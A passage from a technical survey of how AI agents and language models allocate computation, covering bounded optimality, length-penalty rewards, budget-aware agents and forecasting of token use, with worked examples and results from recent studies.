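Claude's effort setting also changes more than the amount of thinking. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, a higher setting makes the model think longer, check more of its work and make more tool calls. A tool call may open a file or run a program, so part of what a user saves at low effort comes from the model observing and acting less.

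### Choosing what to compute takes computation too

One argument for a fixed amount of computation is that choosing which computations to run can take more computation than it saves. Suppose a computation has a computational cost of 0.05 and improves the decision by 0.12 half the time and by nothing otherwise. An agent that always runs it nets 0.01 per decision on average. An agent that knew in advance when it would help would net 0.035. If the computational cost of finding out is more than the difference of 0.025, the agent should run the computation every time.

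Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing takes another calculation, deciding whether to do that one takes yet another, and so on without end. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem and counts it among the best-known paradoxes about agents with limited cognitive abilities.

Russell and Subramanian object on similar grounds to "metalevel rationality", which requires an agent to find the best combination of computations and action for each decision. That problem is often harder than the decision itself. Their alternative is bounded optimality, which applies to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ if it is

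$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program the machine can run and $V$ is the program's average score. Only finitely many chess programs fit in a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. A program that searches every game to its end is not the one, because it would lose on time.

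This stops the regress, because any procedure for choosing computations is part of the program, and the time it takes already affects the score. The designer has to find a good program, by proof, training or trial and error, but the agent doesn't have to justify each computation as it runs.

Russell and Subramanian also prove two results that seem to support using a fixed amount of computation. They consider a machine that sorts letters by running one or more decision procedures, each with a set running time and average quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest average quality among those that finish in time. If there is instead a constant cost per second, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest average quality after subtracting the cost of its running time.

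For example, suppose a machine can run a quick procedure with quality 0.4 that needs two seconds and a slow one with quality 0.7 that needs five. With a deadline at six seconds, it should run only the slow one. If instead each second subtracts 0.15 from the score, it should run only the quick one, which nets 0.10 while the slow one loses 0.05. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, it should run the quick procedure and then the slow one, which scores 0.41 on average, compared with 0.35 for the slow one alone and 0.32 for the quick one alone.

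But in this model the program can't look at a letter before choosing a procedure. If the quick procedure read typed addresses perfectly, a program that could recognise typing in a fraction of a second might do better than either procedure alone. Bounded optimality therefore requires the designer to count the computation used to choose a procedure, but it doesn't imply that the amount of computation should be the same every time.

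The practical reply to the regress is a learned gate that runs so quickly that nobody needs to ask whether it is worth running, such as Muppidi and colleagues' gating policy. Such a gate can still choose badly. In the example with the 0.05 computation, even a gate that itself needed no computation would have to be right in more than 58% of cases to beat running the computation every time. Earlier programs also used quick approximations to estimate the value of computations, and Russell and Subramanian point out that there was no reason to think these approximations were optimal.

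### When the controller draws on the same budget

In some language-model agents, the part that chooses the work is itself a language model and uses a lot of computation. *Thinking Before Thinking*, from researchers at Meta, tests one. Its controller works in cycles of four stages. It updates its notes on progress, proposes further work, weighs the proposals against the remaining budget, and sends instructions to "workers", which do the work. Each stage can take several calls to the model. If a cycle uses $c_t$ controller calls and $w_t$ worker calls, the budget falls to

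$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t-w_t.$$

The researchers compared the staged controller with a simpler agent that had the same workers and the same allowance but made each choice in one call. At the largest allowances, the staged controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models on four benchmarks. On ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its code, the staged controller passed 71.5% of hidden tests with GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200 calls, while the simpler agent passed 63.7%.

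With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, it led 67.2% to 65.3% at 1,200 calls but trailed 56.6% to 62.7% at 400, probably because deciding what to do left too few calls to do it. It also did worse on the chess problems in another benchmark, where a preliminary look at the runs suggested that extra checking had sometimes overturned a correct answer.

The two agents had equal allowances, but they didn't use them equally. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the simpler agent stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or 216. The staged controller used at least 89%, or about 1,070. Its lead of 7.8 points therefore took at least 850 more calls, and would justify them only if a call cost less than about 0.009 points. (Calls also vary in length, so they are a rough measure of computation.)

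Extra calls alone don't explain the lead. With Opus 4.8, the simpler agent went from 376 to 768 calls as its allowance grew, but gained only 2.6 points. Choosing carefully seems to help when the budget is large. But the controllers were only given instructions, not trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether a controller penalized for its calls would have learned to make fewer.

### Learning the task and the amount together

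A second argument is that penalizing computation can interfere with training. The agent may cut back before it has learned to use computation well, and then get little of the practice that would make computing worthwhile. This happened to Orenstein and colleagues' agent early in Breakout, though it recovered. Dynamic Thinker apparently did not recover under the highest penalty in the packing puzzle.

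However, adaptive agents have beaten the best fixed budget in several tests. Dynamic Thinker did so at every penalty on computation in the plain version of the puzzle, even though it had to learn the task and how much to compute at the same time. The gating policy did so in Pac-Man, Tetris, Snake, Hex and Go.

The gating policy's wins don't refute this argument, because Muppidi and colleagues trained the search network first and froze it before training the gate, which is close to the approach this argument supports. Dynamic Thinker is better evidence against the argument, but that evidence comes from one small puzzle, and its losses when computation is penalized heavily are what we would expect if the argument is right. A direct test would train the same agent on the same task twice, once in two stages and once all together.

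### Training under one budget

The third argument is that an agent trained under one budget may be worse at using any other. The main evidence comes from Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*. They took three small language models that could already reason at length and trained them further on mathematics problems, with a limit on tokens per answer. A correct answer finished within the limit earned a reward of 1, and any other answer earned 0.

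They then tested the models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with limits from 512 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy before and after training, first at the training limit and then at the largest limit tested, which was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others. Results after training are averages over three runs.

| Model and training limit | Accuracy at training limit | Accuracy at largest limit | Average tokens used at largest limit |
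|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4,000 | 1.1% → 35.9% | 78.3% → 48.1% | 27,320 → 4,970 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8,000 | 7.8% → 50.2% | 78.3% → 53.7% | 27,320 → 6,220 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 1,000 | 0.0% → 10.9% | 41.1% → 16.3% | 6,850 → 1,050 |
| Gemma4-E2B, 2,000 | 1.1% → 15.9% | 41.1% → 20.6% | 6,850 → 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 1,000 | 3.3% → 26.7% | 59.4% → 34.1% | 6,110 → 1,010 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, 2,000 | 23.3% → 35.9% | 59.4% → 46.3% | 6,110 → 1,970 |

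In all 18 runs, the trained model beat the original at shorter token limits but fell behind at longer ones. The Qwen model trained at 4,000 tokens still led at 16,000, by 47.6% to 38.9%, but trailed at 32,000, by 48.1% to 65.6%. Testing it only near its training limit would have shown only the improvement.

Part of the trained model's gain came from learning to finish its answers. The original Qwen model never completed an AIME answer within 4,000 tokens. When the researchers stopped it at that point and made it answer, its accuracy rose by about nine points, far less than the trained model's gain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same interruption raised accuracy from 4% to 60%, close to the trained model's 67%.

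Stopping early doesn't fully explain the loss at high limits. The researchers deleted the trained model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and had the model continue, up to four times. It used about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy at the 64,000-token limit didn't change.

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues varied the training of Qwen at 8,000 tokens. These are the changes in AIME accuracy relative to the original model, in percentage points, with one run for each variant:

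| Training | At 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Easier problems | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Unfinished answers left out of training | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Extra penalty for the last 512 tokens before the limit | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Model made to answer at the limit | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Strong penalty for departing from the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |

No variant kept both the full gain and the original model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens. The treatment of long answers seems to be the cause. On the standard problems, 79% of the original model's answers ran past 8,000 tokens and would have earned no reward, however promising they were. On the easier problems, only 24% ran that long, and the loss of accuracy was much smaller.

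These results are evidence against some fixed budgets as well as against penalizing computation. The standard reward didn't penalize computation, yet the models learned to write less because they lost the whole reward if they ran out of tokens. A designer who wants to keep the cost of computation out of training therefore needs a limit that useful answers rarely reach, but allowing long answers makes training expensive.

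Shorter reasoning did little harm on some other tasks. The Qwen model trained at 8,000 tokens lost only 2.2 points on GPQA at the highest limit, and its average answer shrank from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On a programming benchmark it lost 1.0 point and used less than a quarter of the tokens. Nemotron gained four points on GPQA after training at 2,000 tokens. If the score included a penalty for tokens, several of these models would beat the originals. But all three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

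Training across many budgets might prevent the damage. Muppidi and colleagues' gating policy worked under many different time limits, but its search network was already frozen, so training under those limits couldn't have made the search worse. Commercial models with several effort levels show that one model can work at different budgets, but not whether it loses accuracy at the highest level as a result.

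Telling a model its budget isn't enough to make the model stay within it. Zavidnyi and colleagues added a sentence to the start of the model's reasoning that gave a budget of 4,000 tokens, while the true limit was 64,000. The original Qwen model still averaged 23,400 tokens. They also trained a model with that sentence and a real limit of 4,000. In the later test, it averaged 2,500 tokens with the sentence and got 38.3% right. Without the sentence, it averaged 5,600 tokens and got 52.2% right, still far below the original model's 27,300 tokens and 76.1%. Removing the stated budget didn't undo the effect of training under it. However, this model had seen only one budget in training, so it had no chance to learn what a larger one would mean.

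## Do language models learn when to think, or only to think less?

Small language models trained with Zavidnyi and colleagues' token limits learned to write less, even on problems where writing more would have helped. A model that had learned when to think would use fewer tokens mainly where further reasoning makes no difference, and would stay accurate on hard problems, even with tasks and budgets it hadn't seen in training. So far, a fixed penalty per token mostly shortens everything. Rewards that depend on the problem or on a stated budget work better, as do small add-on programs that set how long the model may reason. There is little evidence that any of this carries over to new tasks, especially when the budget is in tokens.

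### How a model learns to reason at length

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Developers train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code with tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model DeepSeek-R1 for correct answers in the right format, without accounting for token budgets. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers of the model's preliminary version grew longer on average during training.

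The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same problem several times. If answer $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, and the group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer's score is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and the tokens in below-average answers less likely.

Each reasoning token is a thinking action, since it changes the text the model works from and nothing in the outside world. The model runs its network once for every token it writes, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of computation for comparing runs of the same model. It is a poorer measure for comparing models of different sizes, and it misses computation that produces no tokens.

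### Four ways to charge for tokens

Let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $L$ be the number of reasoning tokens. Most rewards are variations on four forms:

- *A charge on every token*: $r=y-\lambda L$.
- *A charge on correct answers only*: $r=y\,(1-\lambda L)$, a common form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses.
- *A target length*: $r=y-\alpha\,|n-L|$, where the prompt asks for $n$ tokens.
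- *A learned price*: $r=y-\lambda L$, where the training program adjusts $\lambda$ to hold the average length to a budget.

The learned weight on computation is the Lagrange multiplier from the discussion of budgets. At any given weight, this form favours the same answers as the first.

The first two forms look similar but can have opposite effects. Suppose the penalty is 0.00002 per token and the model can write either 200 tokens, for a total penalty of 0.004, or 8,000 tokens, for a total of 0.16. The table gives the expected reward for two problems.

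| | Chance of success | Charge on every token | Charge on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate problem, 200 tokens | 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.498 |
| Moderate problem, 8,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| Hard problem, 200 tokens | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Hard problem, 8,000 tokens | 0.10 | −0.060 | 0.084 |

On the moderate problem, thinking longer earns more under both rewards. On the hard problem, giving up earns more if every token is penalized, but thinking longer earns more if tokens are penalized only when the answer is correct. The first reward favors a long answer only if it adds at least 0.156 to the chance of success, which it does not do on the hard problem. The second requires it to multiply that chance by at least 1.19, and on the hard problem it multiplies it by five.

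If a penalty of 0.00002 reflects what a token is really worth, giving up is the right choice, because the extra 7,800 tokens subtract 0.156 from the reward and add only 0.08. Applying the penalty only to correct answers leaves most of those tokens uncounted, since nine of every ten long answers are wrong. The objection to giving up is that somebody usually just picked the penalty, and the reward is no larger for solving a hard problem than an easy one. A model that stops attempting long solutions in training also gets no chance to improve their 10% success rate.

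GRPO can make matters worse. Suppose the model answers a problem four times, all wrongly, with 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. With a charge on every token, the rewards are −0.04, −0.08, −0.12 and −0.16, so the scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At a tenth of the price the scores would be the same, because dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the price. On a problem that the model always fails, even a very small charge therefore pushes strongly towards short answers. If only correct answers incur the charge, all four rewards are zero and there is no push in either direction. (Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, so the price keeps its effect.)

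This may be one reason length penalties have a poor record. *Think Dense, Not Long* notes that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a more severe failure, in which accuracy collapses abruptly as answers get shorter, often early in training.

### Which problems lose their tokens

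He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested which problems a flat length penalty affects. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with the reward $y-L/L_{\max}$, where $L$ is the length of the answer and $L_{\max}$ is the longest answer allowed. They sorted problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, into four groups by how often the original model had solved them. Answers became shorter in all four groups, so the model had learned to think less regardless of difficulty.

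Accuracy fell less than the giving-up example might suggest. It stayed about the same or rose slightly on the hardest group of problems, and fell slightly on the easiest. It improved on many problems that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. He and colleagues think that on these problems the original model had often found a correct solution, then abandoned it in the course of a long answer. Some of this pattern could be chance. If the same samples were used both to group the problems by difficulty and to measure the original model's accuracy, accuracy on a second test would tend to rise for the hardest group and fall for the easiest, even without training.

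Their measurements on untrained models help explain why the hardest group had so little to lose. Accuracy was low at every length on problems that a model solved at most a quarter of the time, and high at nearly every length on problems that it solved more than three-quarters of the time. On the problems in between, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. A rule that gives the most tokens to the hardest problems would waste many of those tokens. But these measurements compare a model's own answers to the same problem, so they can't show what the model would achieve with far more tokens than it normally uses, or after training on long attempts.

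The saving also didn't last. As the 4-billion-parameter model trained further, its average answer length began to rise again, mostly because wrong answers got longer. He et al. suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which left it producing incoherent text.

Two recent designs make the length penalty depend on the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes only answers close to the maximum length, and multiplies the penalty on correct ones by $s^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of attempts that solve the problem. With $\gamma=1$, a correct answer to a problem that the model solves one time in ten gets a tenth of the full penalty. He et al. instead compare the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves of a group of answers. The reward includes a penalty for length if the shorter half is more accurate, a bonus for length if the longer half is,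 and neither if they tie. Qwen3-4B trained this way used up to 37% fewer tokens than the original model. The largest gain in accuracy over ordinary GRPO was about four percentage points, on problems from a 2026 mathematics contest.

That comparison roughly estimates how much further reasoning helps on each problem, so the method comes closer to teaching *when* to think than a flat length penalty does. The comparison can still mislead, because a model may write more when it is already failing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that failed attempts are longer than successful ones on the same problem. The shorter half of the answers can then score higher even if cutting the longer ones short would not have made them correct.

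### Giving up too late and too early

Giving up saves the most computation when a model recognises early that it can't solve a problem. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On the hardest puzzles, over 80% of the models' futile attempts persisted even when the models were told to admit defeat on problems they couldn't solve. Confident wrong answers to such puzzles used two to three times as many tokens as proper refusals.

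Their remedy gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, with no penalty for tokens. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above one half. Models rarely refuse on their own, so there are few refusals to reward. The researchers therefore copied each failed attempt, replaced its final answer with a refusal and a short summary of what the model had tried, and added the copy to the training data with a reward of 0.

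With this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on Countdown held steady, going from 59.7% to 61.0%. Among the puzzles it failed, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 65.5% to 7.0%. Some of the effect carried over to subjects outside its training. It used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 problems, with a 0.8-point drop in accuracy, and 25% fewer on GPQA science questions, with a 1.5-point drop. The larger Qwen3-14B's accuracy on Sudoku fell from 50.8% to 44.9%, which suggests that it had begun to refuse puzzles it could have solved.

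A simpler method, fine-tuning the models on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals without reinforcement learning, taught them to refuse but not which puzzles to refuse. Both models refused over 90% of Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

On some tasks, models stop too early. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (November 2026) classified the failures of two models that look for details in images. Giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75.1% of failures in one and 85.4% in the other, and the problem persisted after reinforcement learning. In this task, stopping early cuts short the search of the image as well as the reasoning. When a model answers wrongly during training, the paper's proposed method deletes the last attempt, adds a phrase that encourages further exploration and forces another tool call. Models can also stop too early in mathematics. *Balancing the Reasoning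 Load* (2026) finds that they tend to write less on extremely hard problems than on moderately hard ones, and get the extremely hard ones wrong. A uniform length penalty would reinforce this tendency.

Questions with missing information are an easier case, because more reasoning can't supply what is missing. Yet *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows models noting that a question lacks necessary information and then generating many more tokens anyway. Rewarding efficient reasoning made them better at declining to answer. A reward for brevity helps here because the right response is also the shorter one.

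### Asking for a length

With a target length, the user decides how long the model thinks. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with a request to think for $n$ tokens, with $n$ chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They subtracted $\alpha = 0.0003$ from the reward for each token above or below the target, so an answer that missed by 1,000 tokens lost 0.3.

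The average length came within about 3% of the target on mathematics but was off by 20–40% on other subjects, such as law-school admission questions. These are errors in the average, so long and short misses can cancel out. The model's accuracy was 20 to 25 points higher than that of a method that simply cuts off or extends the reasoning at 512 or 1,024 tokens. But the model uses the requested number of tokens on easy and hard problems alike, regardless of how much the reasoning helps.

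Their second version, L1-Max, treats $n$ as a ceiling:

$$r = y\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(n-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big).$$

"Clip" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at exactly $n$ tokens, and the full reward if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter. This penalizes length only in correct answers, at 15 times the per-token rate in the worked example. L1-Max matched a version of the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit but no target. It also outperformed the exact-length version, often with as few as half the tokens, which Aggarwal and Welleck attribute to using fewer on easier problems. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger project that used both rewards in turn, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

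Small changes in such a reward can matter a great deal. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often overran token budgets in its prompt, so they tried to train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to follow such budgets. The model had no earlier reasoning training, and they trained it on Countdown puzzles with a budget of $L$ tokens in the prompt. It earned the usual reward for format and correctness, plus 1 for meeting a length condition. In one variant the answer had to be shorter than $L$, and in the other it had to be within 100 tokens of $L$.

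Only the second variant made the model adhere consistently to the token budget. The first led to very short answers at every budget, probably because a short wrong answer received the same reward as a correct answer that went over budget, and there was no reward for using the budget. With the second variant, accuracy rose when the prompt allowed more tokens, but stayed below that of a model trained on the original reward. Training with the second variant also ran longer, for 1,300 steps instead of 900, and began with a looser tolerance, which narrowed from 600 tokens to 100.

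A model can also keep to a set length without using it well. In one sample answer, the model finds the right equation, writes that it is within 300 tokens, and then repeats the same calculation.

A hard limit on length is simpler and can also save a lot of computation. *ThinkPrune* gives no reward to answers that exceed the limit, and tightens it over several rounds of training. It halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME 2024 with a 2% drop in performance. This is a good trade-off at the shorter length, but Zavidnyi and colleagues' results are a reason to test such a model with higher limits too.

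### Agents that can see their budget

Language models increasingly work as agents, which must divide one budget among many successive actions. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of rewards for this setting. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. Before every turn, the agent was given its total budget and the amount remaining.

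The researchers trained separate agents for budgets of tokens, steps and calls to the apps. Only the token budget limits computation, because the other two limit how often the agent acts but not how long it can think within a step.

They compared ten rewards. Let $R$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. Five of the ten illustrate the main choices:

- *Truncation* stops the agent when it reaches the budget.
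- *Gate* lets the agent continue but pays $R$ only if it stayed within budget, and 0 otherwise.
- *Gate-Neg* pays −1 for going over budget, whether or not the agent succeeds.
- *Rate* subtracts a learned price of between 0 and 1 for going over. Each budget has its own price, which rises if the agent overspends that budget often.
- *Dual* combines a learned price of that kind with a charge that grows with the amount of overspending. Each part subtracts at most 0.5.

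With separate prices, an agent can't make up for overspending on tight budgets by underspending on generous ones.

Untrained agents often failed to work within a budget even when they were told what it was. Given 36 steps, the 9B model finished only 37% of tasks in time and the 4B model 19%, and the 9B model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its episodes. The better rewards improved both figures, compared with both the untrained models and agents trained on success alone. For each budget, Lamb and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best one. On average, the gap was 2.9 percentage points for Dual, 3.3 for Gate, 6.0 for Gate-Neg, 7.5 for Rate and 7.6 for truncation. Each method had one training run per setting, so the difference between Dual and Gate may be noise.

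Gate-Neg shows another form of the giving-up problem. An agent may have to choose between stopping now, for a reward of 0, and continuing, with a chance $p$ of succeeding within budget and otherwise running over. Continuing is worthwhile under Gate-Neg only when $p$ is above one half, but under Gate it is worthwhile whenever $p$ is above zero. Consistent with this, agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets best but finished fewer tasks.

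Neither Gate nor truncation rewards success beyond the budget, but Gate lets the model finish its response and learn from the extra tokens. Large developers have adopted similar penalties. According to Lamb and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a linear penalty. Kimi K3 uses a step-shaped penalty to train a separate expert for each effort level, and its developers then combine the experts into one model.

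When budgets were set in tokens, the 9B agents trained with budget rewards used more tokens on harder tasks and when the budget was larger. Agents trained on success alone also used more tokens on harder tasks, but they largely ignored the stated budget. The budget rewards therefore added a response to the budget, while both kinds of training produced a response to difficulty.

When budgets were set in steps, part of the improvement came from agents making more app calls per step. Agents trained with three of the better rewards averaged about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one. Combining calls is sensible under a step budget, but it reduces the number of turns without reducing computation.

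The results on generalization are encouraging but have the same limitation. The agents coped with budgets between and beyond those used in training, with harder tasks in unfamiliar apps, and with ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks with the same coding interface. But the new budgets covered only steps and app calls, and the new tasks were tested only with step budgets. Nobody has yet shown that these agents still ration tokens well when the tasks change.

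### Trying both and comparing

The most direct way to find out whether a longer thought is worth having is to run the task with it and without it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, do this during training. They stop an agent partway through a task and copy everything, including its memory and remaining budget. One copy gets a short reasoning allowance for the next action and the other gets a long one. Both then follow the same policy to the end. If $Y$ is the quality of the final result and $C$ the total processing from that point on, the pair yields two numbers:

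$$q=Y_{\text{long}}-Y_{\text{short}},\qquad g=\frac{C_{\text{short}}-C_{\text{long}}}{\max(C_{\text{short}},C_{\text{long}})}.$$

A long thought can make $g$ positive by preventing a mistake that would take even more tokens to repair. Counting only the tokens in the current step leaves out this saving.

A network with at most 4,960 parameters learns to predict $q$ and $g$ from the task history. At each step it adds the predicted gain in quality to 0.05 times the predicted saving, then subtracts two learned penalties that grow as the budget tightens. If the total is at least zero, the agent gets the long allowance. The language model does not change. In the memory tasks, the short allowance was 128 tokens and the long one was 1,024, from a total budget of 8,192, so an agent that used all 20 rounds could get the long allowance in at most six of them.

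Yan and colleagues compared this controller with agents that always used one allowance. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Number of tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store | 155 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory, vector store | 155 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory, running summary | 155 | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming | 126 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
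| Customer service | 40 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

PORA was more accurate than the short thinking allowance in all six settings and more accurate than the long one in five, though it beat the long one by only a single task in programming and in customer service. The token savings are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. In programming, PORA solved 93 problems with 0.51 million tokens, while always using the long allowance solved 92 with 1.03 million.

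A controller that chose long allowances at random would also score between always thinking short and always thinking long. Always thinking short solved 86 of the 126 programming problems with 0.26 million tokens. If the number solved rises linearly with tokens, a random mixture that used 0.51 million would solve about 88. By that estimate, choosing when to think longer solved about five more problems, which is promising but could be luck.

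Yan and colleagues ran a different check, in which they shuffled the training targets so that each situation was paired with the result from another. The controller then solved only 83 problems. But it also used only 0.29 million tokens, hardly more than if it had always thought briefly, so the drop may be due as much to less thinking as to badly timed thinking.

The controllers also learned from very little data. The final AppWorld controller used ten new pairs, and thought length changed the quality of the result in only two of them. On the vector-store task, halving the learned charges cut success from 81.3% to 72.9%, below the rate for always thinking long, and doubling them cut it to 76.1%. Each kind of task had its own controller, so the experiments don't show whether a controller would work on a different kind of task.

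### One price for a whole batch

Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, leave the model alone and divide a fixed supply of tokens among many questions. Their method, CLEAR, assumes that reasoning on question $i$ is worth nothing until it reaches some length $\tau_i$. After that its value rises quickly, levels off and declines:

$$\phi_i(t)=\alpha\,(t-\tau_i)\,e^{-\beta(t-\tau_i)}\quad\text{for } t\ge\tau_i.$$

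A small language model predicts $\tau_i$ from the text of the question. CLEAR then searches for the price per token at which the total number of tokens allotted to the questions equals the number available. A question gets tokens until the next one would add less value than the price, or gets none if no number of tokens would add as much value as their total price.

Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all questions, CLEAR gives every question it accepts its own $\tau_i$ plus an equal extra allowance, up to the model's maximum length. It abandons the questions whose $\tau_i$ is above a single cut-off.

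The researchers tested it on mixtures of 500 mathematics questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This table shows accuracy in per cent with an average of 256 tokens per question. The middle column shows the results of a greedy rule that accepts questions in order of predicted length until the tokens run out.

| Mixture of questions | Equal shares | Shortest first | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 | 14.2 | 14.6 |
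| Mostly easy | 9.0 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Mostly hard | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Mainly very easy and very hard | 4.4 | 18.4 | 18.6 |

Giving every question an equal share of tokens does badly because most answers are cut off before they finish. Abandoning the questions that need long answers frees enough tokens to finish the short ones, and the greedy rule gets nearly all of that benefit without putting a price on tokens. With an average of 2,048 tokens per question, CLEAR abandons no questions, and its lead over equal shares shrinks to between 0 and 1.4 points.

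Giving up on hard problems is right in this setting, because the saved tokens go to a question that the model can answer. A model that learns to give up during training may abandon hard problems even when tokens are plentiful. CLEAR's predictor learned from two sets of mathematics problems and still helped on harder contest questions, but the researchers retrained it for programming. CLEAR also needs the whole batch of questions in advance.

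### Can a model predict its own spending?

An agent that rations its own budget needs some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five large models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. Each model first finished a task with no budget, and then the record was replayed to it one turn at a time. After each turn, the model had to give a range for the tokens it would still need, or declare that it could not finish within the budget. The tasks included Sokoban, web-style searches for facts and repairs to real software. In a fourth task, running a warehouse, the budget covered money, time and storage space instead of computation.

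On every task, every model underestimated its remaining needs more often than it overestimated them. Models that were better at a task were not reliably better at forecasting. In the search task, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but its predicted range contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet 4.6. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

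Even these late warnings were useful. Stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. These savings don't count the tokens used to request a forecast at every turn. They also include the warehouse, where the savings were among the largest.

Training helped Qwen2.5-7B more with the easier task, predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed, than with estimating a range for the number of tokens. Practice on worked examples raised its accuracy at predicting success from 25.5% to about 90%. After further reinforcement learning, 47% of its ranges contained the true number of tokens. Reinforcement learning without the worked examples failed, and the models either declared every task impossible or produced invalid answers.

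Little of this carried over to a different task. Lin and colleagues trained two other models on Sokoban and tested them on searches, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on searches and tested it on Sokoban. The models kept between 17% and 36% of the reward they had earned on the task they trained for. At most half of their predictions about whether a run would succeed were correct, and at best about one in ten of the ranges they gave contained the true figure.

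## Do trained agents ration thought as people do?

People ration thought even without an explicit penalty for thinking. For example, they follow a familiar route by habit and stop to think when roadworks block it. Researchers who want to reduce agents' computation often cite this ability. An agent could resemble a person in when it thinks, how much it thinks, or why thinking is costly, but similarity in one respect tells us little about the others. There is fairly good evidence that agents and people are similar in when they think. How much they think is harder to compare, because researchers usually choose the settings that determine this for an agent. The reasons thinking is costly look quite different. For an agent, the cost is a number or a clock in a program, whereas psychologists still disagree about what thinking costs a person.

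### Planning in a maze

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, gave people and agents the same task. Ninety-four people played online on a 4 × 4 grid with a hidden goal and walls between some squares. The edges wrapped round, so a player who walked off the left side came back on the right. In each 20-second episode, the player first searched for the goal. The game then moved the player to a random square, and the player had to get back to the goal as many times as possible. Each return earned a fifth of a US cent.

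The five agents were recurrent networks with 100 units each. At every step, an agent could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of the episode, or run a rollout, which took 120. In a rollout, the network simulated up to eight moves with its learned model of the maze. It then received those moves, and whether they reached the goal, as extra input. A rollout therefore added computation but no new information about the maze.

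Jensen and colleagues subtracted nothing from the reward for a rollout, so its only cost was the opportunity cost of time. If an agent earns $\rho$ per second, a rollout forgoes $0.12\rho$, and each move it saves is worth $0.4\rho$. The reward rate cancels, so a rollout is worthwhile if it shortens the route by more than

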